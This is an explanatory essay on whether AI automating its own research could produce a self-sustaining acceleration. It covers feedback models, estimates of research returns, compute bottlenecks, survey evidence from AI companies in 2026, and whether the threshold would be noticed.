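While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire and equip them. Now suppose AI does all of it, and doubling A doubles R because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so each doubling of A multiplies that rate by 2^(λ − β). Progress keeps speeding up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. The table assumes that β is 1 and that the first doubling after automation takes six months.

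| λ | Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.87 | 10 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 1.15 | 2.9 years |
| 2 | 2 | 1 year |

In 2021 Christiano described the most extreme fast takeoff he found plausible, in which AI output doubles once a year until AI takes over the research, then doubles in six months, then in three. This scenario matches the last row. He thought it unlikely, partly because he expected people and AI working together to make faster progress than AI alone.

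The pace can also change a lot when λ is below β. Suppose λ is 0.8 and automation suddenly multiplies research effort by ten. Software would at first improve 10^0.8, or about 6.3, times as fast. The pace would then decline, returning to its old level only once software was 10,000 times as efficient. If efficiency had been tripling every year, that improvement would take just under four years instead of more than eight. A forecast that extended the old trend would be badly wrong, even though the feedback was too weak to sustain itself.

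### Is λ greater than β?

Whether the threshold is crossed depends only on the ratio λ/β, which we can estimate roughly from historical data. When software and research effort have both been growing steadily, the ratio equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that each has been tripling every year, so their estimate is exactly at the threshold of 1.

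Other published figures put the ratio on either side of 1. One estimate is that software for pretraining improves 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale. With research effort still tripling, the ratio would be ln 2.5 / ln 3, or 0.83. Another estimate is that software for the whole development process improves tenfold a year, which gives 2.1. All of these estimates are indirect, because researchers infer software progress from the part of AI's improvement that computing power doesn't explain, and companies have published little about how much computing power they have used since 2024.

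Records from other kinds of software are also inconclusive. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated in 2024 that the ratio was about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for image recognition. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, took 1.2 as their central value, but their range of 0.4 to 3.6 includes both a loop that quickly fades and one that becomes explosive. They concluded that automating AI research would probably compress more than three years of progress into one, and gave roughly a one in five chance that it would compress more than ten. Daniel Eth and Davidson had also argued that feedback might well be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

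### Can AI researchers work without more chips?

The most common objection to these forecasts is that AI research requires experiments as well as ideas, and automation would add researchers without adding the chips needed to run those experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, with the rest going to experiments and other work.

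The simplest case is a researcher who spends half the time thinking and half waiting for results. An AI that thinks infinitely fast still has to wait, so it would only double the pace. Economists generalise this with a formula in which research effort depends on labour L and experimental computing power E:

R = (½ L^ρ + ½ E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. If it's negative, research effort has a ceiling no matter how much labour is available. With the equal weights used here, that ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ) times the starting level.

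| ρ | Greatest possible speed-up from labour alone |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| 0 or above | No limit |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power, using data on four AI companies, in 2025. They found that it could do so easily in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all in another that allowed for the rising cost of experiments on the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

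Davidson argues for a ρ between −0.2 and 0. He says AI researchers could choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones, and that better software would reduce the compute each experiment needs. If he is right, the ceiling is high enough for progress to accelerate dramatically before reaching it. But some discoveries may show up only in very large models, which would take a lot of compute however carefully the experiments were chosen.

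Writing for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that the debate needed experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could give its teams random amounts of staff and computing power and compare their progress, or do the same with AI agents in place of staff. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

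The size of training runs may also be a bottleneck, because much of the past improvement in software helped large models more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which a model's capability equals its training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If T stays at 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but raising A further does nothing until T increases. They also suggest a more hopeful explanation, that researchers developed methods for large models because they expected to train large models. In that case, AI systems doing research with a fixed supply of chips might find methods suited to that supply.

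AI may also run out of easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples and takes the low-hanging ones. METR tested agents on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that people had achieved a 33-fold speed-up in 82 steps, and that each further 1% took about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. Six AI models then started from a highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 to spend on computing power. At the human rate, that would pay for an improvement of about 4%, but the models made only small contributions. The comparison is uncertain, because METR relied on interviews with two contributors and an AI's estimates of the human effort.

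### How strong is the loop in 2026?

People still do part of the research at AI companies, so the feedback is partial. Cunningham and colleagues measure its strength by how much research effort rises when AI gains one point on Epoch AI's index, the ECI. They estimate that gaining a point requires software that is about 15% more efficient. If λ/β is 1, the loop sustains itself when each point raises research effort by at least 15%.

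They estimate the actual figure from two comparisons. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was doubtful that AI helped engineers. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. The sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, so each point raised productivity by about 9%. To reach the threshold, the staff would have had to become more than nine times as productive over those 16 points.

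The reactor formula applies here too. Suppose software would improve at a rate g from people and chips alone, and feedback adds k times the actual rate s. Then s = g + ks, so s = g / (1 − k). As with the pile, 1/s falls to zero as k approaches 1. The table applies this formula to different readings of the same survey.

| How one reads the survey | Research effort gained per ECI point | k | Pace compared with no feedback |
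|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort really rose fourfold | 9% | 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| It only doubled | 4% | 0.28 | 1.4 times |
| Labour quadrupled, but is a third of research effort | 3% | 0.19 | 1.2 times |
| It rose fourfold, all within the last eight points | 19% | 1.13 | Keeps rising |

Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, which makes the second and third rows more believable than the first. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR's 2026 survey of technical workers produced lower figures than Anthropic's, between 1.4 and 2 times. But the average over 16 points hides any recent increase, and the last row shows that the same fourfold gain would be above the threshold if it had come late enough.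 The 9% figure also combines a survey published with Claude Mythos Preview and the ECI score of another model, so it is less precise than it looks.

There is good evidence that AI's role in research has been growing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes employees going from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write entire files. Cunningham and colleagues, citing the same work, report that the amount of code each engineer merges per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than people in 64% of comparisons, while the 2025 models had been level with them. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on AI agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a chart reproduced in Willison (2026).

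But lines of code and dollars measure how much people use AI, not how much it improves the next model. OpenAI also said that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less.

If companies spend their research budgets efficiently, AI labour's effect on research should be proportional to its share of the budget. Older estimates suggest that one ECI point has about the same effect as running 15–30% more AI researchers. To raise total research effort by 15%, AI labour would then need to account for at least half of research spending. No AI company publishes this share, though it would be one of the most useful numbers for judging how near the threshold is.

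The 1.9-fold speed-up that METR found in Anthropic's internal capability index offers a rough check. If all of the speed-up came from feedback, and the pace had settled, k would be 1 − 1/1.9, or about 0.47 (range 0.33 to 0.64). This is close to the first row of the table, but that may be a coincidence, because catching up with competitors or using more chips would also make the index rise faster.

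Evidence as of 2026 suggests that AI is already speeding up its own development, but probably not yet enough to sustain the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues reach the same conclusion, though they describe their calculation as very rough. METR doesn't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and doesn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Would anyone notice the crossing?

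A company's AI research could begin to sustain itself without a visible change of pace. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, which compares the research productivity gained from a small improvement with the productivity lost as further progress gets harder. Above 1, small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. In the paper's model, more money and staff speed up progress without changing this number, so rapid progress doesn't prove that the number is above 1.

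The length of a development cycle limits how quickly the effect appears. If each cycle takes six months and the reproduction number is 1.1, the effect of an extra improvement takes at least 3.6 years to double. If the number is 2, the effect can double in six months. As in the reactor, the pace after the number passes 1 depends on how far above 1 it goes. Burtsev also expects the number to fall again as a given approach to AI runs out of improvements, unless a new discovery makes more possible.

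Measuring one company may not show whether the whole field has crossed the threshold, because companies learn from one another. If each improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 as much further improvement at the same company and 0.4 as much at the other, neither could sustain an acceleration alone. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, so the field could cross the threshold of 1 while each company measured only 0.7 internally. Burtsev's model includes this effect, but he has no data on how large it is, and it would be smaller if companies kept their methods secret.

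### Which abilities would speed up?

AI could speed up its own development by being good at AI research, even if it couldn't run a hospital or negotiate a treaty. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow abilities, which feed back into research, from broad ones, which affect the economy. They think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to come first in the narrow abilities, where a computer can easily check the results.

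Even within AI research, some parts are easier to check than others. Suppose a training method has two necessary steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step a hundred times as efficient cuts the total computing power by just under half, and improving it further saves almost nothing more. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI can also improve the remaining steps.

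A narrow acceleration could still become a broad one. AI agents that only search for better training methods might find one that lets models learn from very few examples. Such models could learn skills in fields with little data and no quick way to check results, and progress there could then speed up too.
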